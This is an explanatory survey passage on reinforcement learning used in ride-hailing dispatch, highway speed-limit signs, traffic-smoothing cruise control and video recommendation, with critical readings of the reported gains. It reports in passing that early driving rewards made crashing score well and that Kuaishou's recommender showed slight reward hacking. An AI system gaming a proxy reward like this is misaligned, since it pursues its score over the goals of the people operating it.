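*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the reliably measured gains from DiDi's reinforcement learning dispatcher are around one percent because the system it replaced was already strong. The average can also include losses in some cities. In DiDi's test of its online dispatcher, driver income rose by 2.0 percent in one large city but fell by 0.7 percent in a smaller one, where riders and drivers were more spread out.

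The short test blocks are another reason for caution. DiDi tested ALIGN-HOLD in 30-minute blocks and GenMatch in one-hour blocks, while Lyft's market took two to three hours to settle. Changes that act mainly within a batch may take effect faster. But if they also shift drivers around the city over several hours, short blocks will mix the effects of the old and new systems.

In GenMatch's simulations of three cities, DiDi's 2021 online learner completed 0.5 to 0.7 percent fewer trips than the company's current production system. Two methods that model cooperation between several agents did even worse, so adding such a model does not always improve matching. These comparisons come from the GenMatch paper, which proposes a competing method. GenMatch still uses an estimate of future value, as the earlier approach did, as one of the inputs for scoring each match.

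## Speed limits and automated cars on a Nashville highway

More than 160,000 vehicles a day use Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville, Tennessee, and drivers heading into the city meet stop-and-go traffic in the morning rush hour. Researchers have used reinforcement learning on this highway in two projects. One sets the speed limits on overhead signs, and the other adjusted the cruise control of 100 cars during one week in November 2022. Both projects trained their systems offline in simulation, whereas Lyft's matching system learns online.

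### How the signs choose a speed limit

Variable speed limits warn drivers of slow traffic ahead, so they can brake before reaching the back of a queue. The Tennessee Department of Transportation launched such a system on 17 miles of the highway in June 2023. At first, a hand-written rule set limits close to the speed of traffic. A learned policy replaced the rule on March 8, 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning for speed limits.

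The system has 67 signs, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. Each sign is an agent, and all the agents share one policy. Every 30 seconds, each agent receives five numbers:

- the speed of traffic at its own radar sensor, which is usually just past the sign
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor
- the speed and the occupancy at the next sign upstream, the one that drivers pass earlier
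- the limit that the next sign downstream has just chosen.

The agent then chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour for all lanes. Its reward has three parts:

$$r = w_a r_a + w_s r_s + w_m r_m$$

The adaptability term $r_a$ penalizes a high limit in congested traffic, the safety term $r_s$ favors a smooth series of reductions before a queue, and the mobility term $r_m$ favors a high limit when traffic allows it. The weights set the balance between them. All three terms concern the limits on the signs, so the reward is a proxy for the highway agency's goals of fewer crashes and less delay.

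The agents choose speed limits in order, starting with the sign furthest downstream. If that sign is at the back of a queue and its agent chooses 30 mph, the next agent upstream can choose 40, and the two after that 50 and 60. A driver then sees 60, 50, 40 and 30, with the first reduced limit about a mile and a half before the last. An agent doesn't have to predict its downstream neighbor's choice, which removes one source of instability that arises when agents act at the same time.

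### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with multi-agent PPO in a commercial traffic simulator. The simulated road was seven miles long, with eight signs before a busy on-ramp. Traffic entered at 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour for the first hour, which created a queue, and at half that rate for the second hour, which let the queue clear.

The researchers assumed that only 5 percent of drivers would obey the signs. Real compliance could be much higher than the share of drivers willing to obey, because a driver who slows down also holds back the cars behind. They then tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 signs, several bottlenecks and various compliance rates.

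*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, measured how much the simulation differed from the real highway. The researchers took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulated runs and 1,000 from the rush hour on each of ten real days. They compared the sets using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match another. The simulated runs were very similar to each other. The real days differed more from each other, and the differences between simulated runs and real days were larger still.

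The real sensors also sent readings more often than the simulated ones, every 30 seconds instead of once a minute.

Zhang and colleagues call the policy robust to this mismatch because the safety rules rarely had to correct its choices. This shows that the policy usually chose acceptable limits on unfamiliar data, but not that those limits were the best for traffic.

### The action mask and the safety rules

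United States standards for road signs allow a limit to fall by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. The safety term in the reward encourages this but does not guarantee it. The researchers therefore added an *action mask*, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If $a_{\text{down}}$ is the limit on the next sign downstream, the agent can choose only limits that satisfy

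$$a \le a_{\text{down}} + 10$$

For example, if the next sign shows 40, the agent can choose 30, 40 or 50. The mask does not restrict how quickly limits can rise as drivers leave a queue.

Three safety rules can then change the chosen limit:

1. **Speed matching.** The posted limit should be close to the real speed of traffic. The rule applies when the agent chooses 30, or when it chooses 70 on a crowded road. If the agent chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 47, and the next sign shows 50, the rule raises the limit to 50.
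2. **Maximum limit.** Some stretches have a maximum of 55 or 65, and operators can set a lower one during roadworks. The rule reduces any higher limit to that maximum.
3. **No single bounce.** A series such as 30, 60, 50 would tell drivers to speed up and then slow down again half a mile later. The rule lowers the middle limit to that of a neighboring sign. (The 2024 paper uses the lower neighbor and the 2025 paper the higher one.)

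The speed-matching rule makes the limits easy to explain to drivers, but it also restricts what the system can achieve. In principle, a controller could slow traffic well before a jam to give it time to dissolve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule prevents such strategies, so the signs mainly warn drivers about existing slow traffic.

### How often the rules changed a decision

The agents made 34,032,683 decisions between March 8 and September 8, 2024. The table gives the share that reached the signs without a correction from any of the three safety rules.

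| Signs and period | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, all hours | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Signs with the usual 70 maximum, all hours | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Signs with the usual 70 maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The first and third rows differ because a few signs have a lower maximum. All the agents share one policy, so the agents for those signs also choose 70 when the road is clear, and the rule corrects them every time.

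The 98 percent figure overstates the policy's independence. It counts decisions after the action mask has removed forbidden choices, and the researchers don't report how often the mask changed what the policy would have done. It also includes nights and other quiet periods, when 70 mph is an easy choice. In the eastbound afternoon peak, the safety rules changed more than one decision in eight, even at signs with the usual maximum.

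### Whether the signs warned drivers in time

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether drivers received a warning before they reached slow traffic. If a car's speed falls below 30 between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 when the car passed it. A warning is false if the sign shows 30 but the car stays above 40 until the next sign.

The test covered seven westbound signs over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. On that stretch, 276 cameras record the path of each vehicle. The researchers used these records to simulate cars driving through the measured traffic, and compared the cars' speeds with the posted limits. They also calculated the limits that would have been posted under the older rule in the same conditions.

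| Controller | Data given to the controller | Data used to judge it | Slow traffic correctly warned of | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rule | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows. The learned policy missed 11.4 percent of the situations that needed a warning, and the older rule missed 25.6 percent. Their rates of false warnings were almost the same. However, the older rule was not controlling the signs at the time, so the comparison shows which controller described the traffic better, but not how traffic would have behaved under the older rule.

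The first row shows how coarse data can mislead an evaluation. When the researchers judged the policy with the same kind of radar data that it used as input, it seemed to miss only 2 percent of slow traffic. Radar readings are averages over time, so they hide short slowdowns. If traffic moves at 45 mph for one minute and at 15 mph for the next 30 seconds, the average is 35 mph, and the data show no need for a warning. This probably also explains why false warnings looked more common in the radar data, since some correct warnings would appear to have had no cause.

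Better sensors would help more than the first row suggests. When the policy received camera data averaged over all lanes, without retraining, its rate of correct warnings rose from 88.6 to 94.0 percent, and with a separate limit for each lane it reached 96.1 percent. About half of the missed warnings were therefore due to the radar data rather than the policy.

The policy also reacted quickly to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. It took less than a minute on average, while the older rule took 2.15 minutes and the first entry in the traffic center's records came after more than nine minutes. Although the policy itself has not changed, some staff at the center now respond to an unusual change in the signs by checking the nearby cameras for a possible crash.

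### What the crash figures can support

According to the paper's abstract, the speed limit system reduced crashes by 26 percent. This figure comes from comparing the year before the June 2023 launch with the year after. Zhang and colleagues call the system active when a sign shows a speed below its maximum limit. For the earlier year, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when the system would have been active. The totals below are sums of the first two rows.

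| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System active, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| System inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The researchers do not show how they arrived at 26 percent, but it equals the 14 percent fall plus the 12 percent rise. They may have meant that crashes would have risen by 12 percent everywhere without the system. In that case, crashes would have risen from 18.4 to 20.7 a month (18.4 × 1.123). The actual figure of 15.8 is 24 percent below that, so the correct effect is slightly smaller than 26 percent.

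That calculation also assumes that crashes in heavy and light traffic would have increased at the same rate. The system is active mostly in congestion and inactive when traffic flows freely, so the two groups of crashes may have different causes.

The way the researchers sorted the crashes could also have affected the results. They had records of what the signs showed in the second year, but had to reconstruct this for the first. If the reconstruction counted the system as active too often, some crashes would appear to move from the active group to the inactive one, even if the road became no safer. The figures fit this explanation, since monthly crashes fell by 2.6 in the active group and rose by 2.9 in the inactive group. They also fit the researchers' explanation that the system offset a general rise in crashes. Traffic grew by 6.6 percent between the two years, so total crashes per vehicle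 fell by about 5.5 percent.

The fall in crashes could also be due to chance. The first row corresponds to about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next. If crashes happen independently, the standard error of the difference is about 20, so a fall of 31 is only about 1.5 standard errors.

Secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash, fell from about 86 a year to 43. This drop is harder to explain by chance because it is nearly four standard errors. Early warnings could plausibly have caused it, but the highway project also includes signs that close blocked lanes and new signal timings on nearby roads for use after major crashes. The comparison does not separate the effects of these measures from those of the speed limits.

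None of these figures measures the effect of the learned policy alone. The second year ended in June 2024, so the older rule controlled the signs for most of it and the learned policy for only about 15 weeks. The researchers combined the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. They describe the results as preliminary and expect the numbers to change with more data. The evidence that the learned policy is better than the older rule comes from the warning tests, which did not measure crashes.

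### Why a few cars might smooth traffic

The second project tried to reduce stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly can cause the next driver to brake harder, and so on. If each driver slows by 10 percent more than the one ahead, a dip of 5 miles per hour grows to 13 after ten cars and 34 after twenty. The wave travels backwards along the road, and the cars waste fuel by braking and accelerating.

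A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently and absorb part of a stop-and-go wave. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) cites an earlier experiment with about 20 cars on a circular track, in which one car with a hand-designed controller reduced fuel use by 20 to 40 percent. Reducing these waves is harder on a highway because drivers can change lanes and the controller can't influence most of the traffic.

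Jang and colleagues used ordinary PPO to train a single agent, which controlled one automated car in a simulator. The first car in the simulator repeated the recorded speeds of a real car on Interstate 24. The automated car drove second, ahead of 24 simulated human drivers, whose standard driving model made waves grow in dense traffic.

Training the agent for one car avoided the problem of several agents learning at once, but the agent never practiced with other automated cars whose behavior was changing. On the highway, every car with the policy ran a copy of the same fixed networks. The cars did not communicate with each other, though all received information from a central server.

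### Rewards that led to crashes and huge gaps

The researchers wanted to reduce the total fuel used by all the cars, but a single reward at the end of each simulation would have made learning slow. They used fuel consumption at each step as a proxy instead, and needed several attempts to find a version that worked.

The first reward penalized only the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration. The simulated cars opened large gaps and sometimes crashed. A crash ended the simulation and stopped the penalties, so crashing could score better than continuing to drive.

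The second version added a fixed bonus for every step and a penalty for gaps that were too small or too large. The crashes continued, and most policies worsened fuel economy. Even when the automated car saved fuel, there were no fuel savings across the traffic as a whole.

The third version counted the fuel used by the automated car and the 24 cars behind it, and each simulation lasted longer. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across all the cars improved by 20 percent in simulation. But the automated car kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for the size of the gap.

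The reward for the deployed policy was

$$r = 1 - c_1 a^2 - c_2 (v - v_{\text{target}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_i - c_4 P$$

Here $a$ is the car's acceleration, $v$ is its speed, $E_i$ is the fuel car $i$ is using at that moment, and $n$ is the number of cars counted. $P$ is 1 if the gap is outside the allowed range and 0 otherwise. A central planner sets the target speed using traffic data for road segments about half a mile long. These data are about three minutes old, so the target is only a rough guide to conditions ahead.

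The fuel reward needed the gap limits because a car uses the least fuel per second when stopped. Without the limits, the best policy under a pure fuel penalty would have been to block the road.

### Safety limits on the cars

An early version of the controller set the car's acceleration directly. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a backup rule for this version that brakes as hard as allowed when the gap $h$, in meters, becomes too small:

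$$h \le 6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}\right]$$

By design, the rule overstates the car's own speed. If both cars travel at 30 meters per second, they are not getting closer, so a rule based on their true speeds would allow a gap of one meter. With the overstated speed, the car brakes if the gap is 30 meters or less.

For the 100-car test, Jang and colleagues instead had their policy adjust the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control on Nissan Rogue cars. The cruise control then handled the acceleration and braking, while a human driver steered each car.

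This gave the policy less control, but it kept the manufacturer's safety systems and made it possible to run the test on many more cars. The policy also no longer received the distance to the car ahead, only a signal that there was a car within about 80 meters.

After test drivers complained about comfort, the researchers limited the speed setting to between 15 miles per hour below and 5 above the car's average speed over the previous second. The setting also had to stay between 20 and 73 miles per hour.

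The deployed controller combined two neural networks. One had learned to smooth slow traffic well, but in simulated free-flowing traffic it reduced average speed by at least 27 percent. The researchers used it only below 60 miles per hour and switched to a second network above that speed.

### Five days on the road

The test ran from November 14 to 18, 2022. On Monday, more than 80 cars used their ordinary cruise control while five tried the learned policy. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. More than 80 cars used the learned policy on Wednesday and Thursday, and 100 did on Friday.

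Most of the problems came from the software around the policy. The cars were supposed to use the policy only when driving west. At first they checked their direction by comparing successive GPS positions, but in stationary traffic, small errors could make a car appear to be driving the wrong way. The researchers eventually matched each position to a map of the road and took a vote over the last ten results.

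On Wednesday, the speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday, it responded slowly or not at all because its calculations had become too demanding. The researchers fixed this by storing the results for reuse and listed no problems for Friday. Training with a single simulated car does not reveal the risk that a shared server can fail for every car at once.

### Fuel savings in simulation and on the road

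In one simulation of congested traffic, average fuel economy rose by 9.1 percent when 4 percent of the cars used the deployed policy. The benefit depended heavily on the type of traffic. Figures from Jang and colleagues imply that the cars used about 3 percent less fuel per mile at a bottleneck and 17 to 23 percent less when a strong wave passed through. There was almost no change in free-flowing traffic.

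Lane changes can reduce these savings because human drivers move into the gaps that automated cars leave. Lichtlé and colleagues tested this with the earlier controller that set acceleration directly. They trained it without lane changes, then added them in some of the tests. The table shows the improvement in miles per gallon across 200 simulated cars for three of the six recorded drives.

| Recorded traffic | 4% automated, no lane changes | 4% automated, with lane changes | 10% automated, no lane changes | 10% automated, with lane changes |
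|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1, mostly free-flowing | +4.3% | +6.1% | +7.3% | +8.4% |
| Drive 5, slow and fast periods | +17.1% | +8.4% | +22.6% | +15.8% |
| Drive 6, many stop-and-go waves | +20.0% | +15.4% | +29.0% | +18.6% |

Lane changes halved the benefit on the fifth drive when 4 percent of the cars were automated. On the sixth drive, the remaining gain was 15.4 percent, but the road could carry 5 percent fewer cars. A highway agency might not accept that trade-off at rush hour.

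The road test did not produce a comparable percentage because Jang and colleagues could not know how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the automated cars, and conditions varied too much to compare one day with another. Instead, they used the highway cameras to compare vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active automated car. On average, vehicles close behind one had less variable speeds and used less fuel, with fuel use estimated by a model from speed, acceleration, road slope and vehicle type.

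They also compared how widely speeds and accelerations varied in slower traffic on Friday morning. Their measure of this spread was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 meters behind an automated car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 meters behind. The lower figure is consistent with smoother traffic close behind the automated cars, but those vehicles may also have been in different traffic from the ones further back.

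Another weakness of the fuel result is that the researchers measured fuel used per unit of time. Vehicles close behind the automated cars used less fuel by this measure, but they also drove more slowly, so they may not have used less fuel over a whole trip. For example, a car that burns 1 gallon an hour at 25 miles per hour uses less fuel per hour than one that burns 1.1 gallons an hour at 30, but it travels 25 miles on a gallon, while the faster car travels about 27.

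The automated cars were also rarer than in the simulations. They accounted for about 1 percent of the week's camera data, although their share was higher during the westbound rush hour. Jang and colleagues say their findings are preliminary and could change with further analysis. The road test supports the idea that the cars smoothed traffic, but it does not confirm the savings predicted in simulation.

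### Fixed policies on a changing road

Both systems respond to changing traffic through their inputs. A sign lowers its limit when its sensors detect a queue, and a car changes its speed setting when the planner's target changes. Because neither policy changes during use, engineers can test the same policy that will run on the road. Before releasing each new version of the sign software, they run it on live traffic data for about a month without letting it control the signs.

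The sign rules prevent combinations of limits that would break regulations or confuse drivers, while the factory cruise control keeps each car from hitting the one ahead. Neither safeguard checks whether the policy still improves traffic.

The sign project had gone through 16 software releases by December 2024, including refinements to the speed limit algorithm, and the car project changed its software almost every day of the test. But someone has to notice when a change is needed. If drivers began to ignore the speed limits, the sensors would still measure the speed of traffic, but none of the policy's five inputs would show that the signs no longer affected that speed.

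## Video recommendation trained by reinforcement learning

The highway policies stayed fixed between software releases. Video platforms retrain theirs far more often, because new videos arrive constantly and viewers' interests shift.

As in the toy video app, the state is the viewer's history and the reward is usually a measure of engagement, but the action is a whole list of videos. Some platforms add survey answers to the reward. Most recommenders score a video by the viewer's immediate response, but one trained by reinforcement learning can also credit a video for what the viewer does afterwards.

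### YouTube's policy gradient

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that picks candidates from millions of YouTube videos. A separate model ranks these candidates along with those from other such systems before viewers see them. A neural network summarizes the viewer's history as a state $s$, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each video a probability. A video that the viewer doesn't click earns no reward. The return $R_t$ is the sum of the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours.

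The learning algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient points towards parameters that make the chosen video $a_t$ more likely, and $R_t$ scales the update. A video followed by an hour of viewing therefore gains more probability than one followed by five minutes.

This rule is correct only if the current policy chose the videos. YouTube's data came from older versions of the policy and from other recommenders, so a video could gain probability just because those systems had shown it often. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten items that have rewards of 1 to 10. The old policy shows the worst item 18 percent of the time and the best item 2 percent. A learner that doesn't correct for the old policy's choices favors the middle items and gives the best item a probability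 of only 4.5 percent, the same as the worst.

### Correcting for older policies

The remedy is to multiply each term by an *importance weight*, the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the old policy's probability $\beta$:

$$\omega = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

YouTube's team could not record $\beta$ directly, partly because it did not control all the other recommenders, so it trained a second output of the network to estimate $\beta$ from the logs.

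Suppose the old policy showed a cooking video 1 percent of the time and a sports video 99 percent of the time, while the new policy would show each half the time. A cooking record gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and a sports record gets 0.5/0.99 = 0.505. The weights average 1, but their variance is 24.3.

If viewers watch the cooking video for 10 minutes and the sports video for 5, the new policy would earn 7.5 minutes on average. An estimate from 100 old records depends heavily on how many of them happen to be cooking records:

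| Cooking records | Chance | Estimate | Estimate with weights capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 | 37% | 7.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 2 | 18% | 12.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

With two cooking records, the estimate is longer than the time anyone spends watching either video. The cap reduces the variance of the weights to 3.8 but makes the estimate too low on average (4.5 minutes instead of 7.5).

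YouTube capped its weights at about 20. When Chen and colleagues raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52 percent. They suggest that the policy may have overfitted to a few rare records that happened to have high rewards.

A full correction would also multiply in the weights of all the viewer's later recommendations. Ten weights of 2 multiply to 1,024, so the variance grows quickly. Chen and colleagues left out the later weights and accepted a small bias. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) multiplies weights over several steps to train on whole sessions.

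### Adjusting for several videos

The standard correction leads to a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the single best video, which is a poor way to fill a page. Chen and colleagues therefore considered the chance that a video appears at least once when the system draws $K$ times from the policy, which is $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Using this chance in place of $\pi$ adds a multiplier to each update:

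$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K$ = 16, a good video with a probability of 0.1 percent gets an update almost 16 times as large as before. At 30 percent, the video is almost certain to appear, and its update is only 0.08 times as large as before, so other good videos can gain probability. The derivation assumes that the viewer interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's return does not depend on the others shown.

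### What YouTube's live tests found

YouTube introduced three changes in sequence and tested each for several days:

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data from more varied recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjustment for several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The recommendations varied because the system sampled videos according to their probability instead of always taking the most probable ones. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, each improved system became the baseline for the next test, so the gains cannot be added together.

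Importance weights nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the videos the old model ranked highest. Chen and colleagues interpret the rise in videos viewed as a sign of "more enjoyment". But if total viewing time stayed the same, people watched each video for slightly less time on average and may have abandoned more of them.

In the tests of the two corrections, almost all the training data came from viewers who saw the old model's recommendations. The results therefore show how well a new policy learns from the old model's data, but not how it would behave after months of learning from data on its own recommendations.

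### SlateQ and the value of a list

SlateQ, a second method tested on YouTube, estimates long-term value explicitly. The difficulty is the number of possible lists, since even 20 videos make 1,140 different sets of three. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, avoid learning a value for each list (or "slate") by making two assumptions. The viewer picks at most one video from a list, and the reward and the viewer's next state depend only on that pick. The value of list $A$ is then

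$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\,\bar{Q}(s,i)$$

Here $P(i \mid s,A)$ is the chance that the viewer picks video $i$, and $\bar{Q}(s,i)$ is the long-term engagement that follows if they do.

Suppose a viewer has a 60 percent chance of picking a celebrity clip that leads to 10 minutes of viewing, a 20 percent chance of picking a documentary that leads to 30, and a 20 percent chance of leaving. The list's expected viewing time is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 12 minutes. If the platform replaces the celebrity clip with a less tempting lecture that leads to 25 minutes, each of the three outcomes might have a chance of one third. The expected viewing time then rises to (25 + 30)/3 = 18.3 minutes, but a recommender that maximized clicks would keep the celebrity clip because the viewer is more likely to leave without it.

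The second assumption is only approximate, because a thumbnail the viewer ignores may still make them curious later. In simulation, SlateQ still did better than a short-term recommender when viewers chose videos differently than it assumed.

For the live test on YouTube's home page, Ie and colleagues replaced the ranking model's estimate of immediate engagement with SlateQ's estimate of long-term engagement and kept the other parts of the score. A small fraction of users received the new recommendations for three weeks. Their sessions had significantly more engagement time than sessions with the existing system, which was already highly optimized for immediate engagement.

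SlateQ depends on repeated retraining. Each new model estimates the value of the policy that produced the latest data, and the system then chooses the lists with the highest estimated values. With enough exploration, repeating these steps leads to the best policy if viewers' behavior follows fixed rules. If their behavior drifts, each model is fitted to conditions that have already started to change.

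### Generative recommenders

YouTube's REINFORCE system and SlateQ each fit into one stage of a longer pipeline. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built OneRec, which replaces the separate stages with one model. As described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model generates a recommendation much as a language model generates text, one token at a time. Each video has an identifier made of three tokens, which run from coarse to fine. Each token has 8,192 options, so there are about 550 billion possible identifiers.

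The model first learns to predict which videos people watched in the past. Those videos came from Kuaishou's older recommender, so imitation alone would mostly reproduce its choices. Kuaishou then uses reinforcement learning:

1. For 1 percent of users, the model generates 512 candidate videos.
2. A separate reward model gives each candidate a score, which combines predictions of behavior such as clicks, likes, comments and long views.
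3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get an advantage $A$.
4. A clipped update, similar to PPO, makes videos with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The reward model lets the policy learn from videos that nobody has watched yet. Chen and colleagues had rejected methods that keep a new policy close to the old one, because videos and viewers change quickly and feedback is slow to collect. OneRec can update its policy in small steps because it does not need viewers' reactions to each new version.

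In a one-week test on 5 percent of traffic, the generative model alone roughly matched the old pipeline. Time spent in Kuaishou's main app rose by 0.01 percent, while likes fell by 2.0 percent and new follows by 2.9 percent. When the reward model also selected among the generated videos, time spent rose by 0.54 percent in the main app and 1.24 percent in a lighter version, and likes and follows rose too. Much of the benefit therefore came from this selection step. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning with the combined score raised time spent in the two apps by 0.26 and 0.22 percent.

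### When the reward model is wrong

In early experiments, Kuaishou used only the predicted chance that a person would watch the video as the reward. With 32 generated candidates, OneRec without reinforcement learning increased watch time by 1.6 percent over the old pipeline and reduced the number of videos viewed by 4.2 percent. With reinforcement learning, the increase in watch time was 3.2 percent, but the drop in videos viewed was 9.9 percent. The *OneRec Technical Report* warns that longer watch time does not necessarily mean better recommendations.

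Another experiment compared candidates from the original model with candidates from the policy as it learned. The learning policy's candidates raised the predicted reward by 5.6 percent but increased app time by only 1.56 percent, compared with 1.51 percent for the original model's. The report attributes the mismatch between reward and app time to slight *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without achieving the goal behind it.

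Kuaishou later had enough traffic on OneRec to train it on viewers' own responses. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that app time rose 0.30 percent with these responses and 0.27 percent with the reward model. Training on real responses avoids the errors of a prediction model, but the responses are still proxies for whether people benefit.

Predicted rewards are still in use. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a ranking model's scores as the reward for Kuaishou's shopping recommendations. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) also takes its reward from a ranking model, but counts it only if the output passes thresholds for alignment, diversity and length. *Recommendation as Generation* (2026), which describes a system that both generates and recommends videos, adds predicted engagement to real clicks and purchases because the real signals are rare and slow to arrive.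 If a ranking model overrates a certain kind of video, a policy trained on its scores will learn to supply more of that kind.

### Why policy updates become unstable

Reinforcement learning also damaged OneRec's ability to produce valid identifiers. After training, more than half of its outputs matched no real video. Lowering the probability of low-scoring videos had also lowered the probability of many valid tokens, until the model could barely distinguish them from invalid ones. Kuaishou added a reward for valid identifiers, which raised the valid share to 95 percent and increased watch time by 0.30 percent.

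Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, a November paper by researchers at a Chinese university and Kuaishou, trace such instability to the ratio $r$ between a choice's current probability and its probability when the system generated the data. They identify three faults in common clipped methods:

- **Lost signals.** If a good choice's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.13 percent, the ratio is 1.3. With a clipping limit of 1.2, the choice stops contributing to learning, although it is still very rare.
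- **Unlimited negative updates.** Clipping does not limit the ratio for a bad choice whose probability has risen. If it has gone from 0.1 to 5 percent, the ratio is 50, and this one example can dominate the update.
- **No regard for current confidence.** A bad choice that the model almost never makes still gets a full-sized push downwards if its ratio is near 1.

OneRec had already limited the second fault by capping the ratio for bad choices. Zheng and colleagues' method, *gradient-bounded policy optimization*, addresses all three. In its simplest form, the size of the update for a choice with current probability $p$ and old probability $q$ is proportional to

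$$|A|\,\frac{p(1-p)}{d}, \qquad d = \begin{cases}\max(q,\,p) & \text{for a good choice}\\ \max(q,\,1-p) & \text{for a bad choice}\end{cases}$$

For the bad choice whose probability rose from 0.1 to 5 percent, the ordinary update is proportional to 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, while the bounded update is proportional to 0.05 and shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes rarer.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on public datasets, mainly Amazon product reviews, not on a live platform. On beauty products, the share of users whose next item appeared in the top ten recommendations rose from 6.8 percent before reinforcement learning to 7.5 percent after it. The method's main advantage over competing methods was more stable training. With a second type of model, one competing method reached 7.7 percent on the same data before its training collapsed, while the bounded method reached 7.4 percent.

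The researchers counted a collapse when this share fell more than two percentage points below its previous best. They recorded 88 collapses in one set of repeated experiments, and in 75 of them the share fell by more than two points in a single pass through the data. None of the collapsed runs recovered. A platform that retrains continuously would need to catch such a failure before deploying the new model.

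### Cooperating agents inside one platform

Most large recommenders still have separate stages, which often run on different groups of computers. *MaRCA* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) treats these stages as cooperating agents. The system recommends advertisements at the online retailer JD.com, but its pipeline is similar to a video recommender's. The agents decide how much computation to use on each request, for example by choosing which sources to search and how many candidates to pass to the next stage.

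The stages depend on each other because the ranking stage can only choose from what the earlier stages find. JD.com trains the agents together on stored data, using a form of value decomposition like QMIX, and each agent then acts on local information. The system chooses the combination of actions $\mathbf{a}$ with the highest

$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \lambda\, C(s,\mathbf{a})$$

where $Q$ is the expected revenue, $C$ is the computation needed and $\lambda$ is a price for computation. Suppose a thorough search earns 6 cents and uses 4 units, while a quick one earns 5 cents and uses 2. At a price of 0.3 cents per unit, the thorough search is better (4.8 against 4.4). At 0.6 cents, the quick one is better (3.8 against 3.6). A controller forecasts traffic and adjusts the price, so the system can respond to a busy hour without retraining its agents.

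In a four-week test, advertising revenue rose by 16.67 percent with no additional computation. This revenue is the agents' shared reward, which makes cooperation easier but does not measure whether the advertisements were useful to shoppers.

### New videos, drifting tastes and changed goals

Video platforms handle most change by retraining on recent data, without the change detectors described earlier. YouTube's REINFORCE model trained continuously on events less than 24 hours old. OneRec trains on a live stream of data. Every 1,000 training steps, it updates the copy of the model that generates its practice recommendations.

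New videos have no viewing records, so retraining alone does not tackle the problem of recommending them. YouTube's policy had separate parameters for each video and needed some data on a video before it could learn when to recommend it. Sampling helped collect that data, but Chen and colleagues considered fully random recommendations too likely to be inappropriate. OneRec builds a video's identifier from its caption, speech and images, so a new cooking video can share identifier tokens with older ones and the model can apply what it learned from them.

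OneRec can adapt to some changes in taste without updating its parameters. Its input includes the viewer's last 20 interactions, so a sudden interest in cooking can change its recommendations before the next update. Slower changes are harder to interpret, because the platform's own recommendations may have influenced them.

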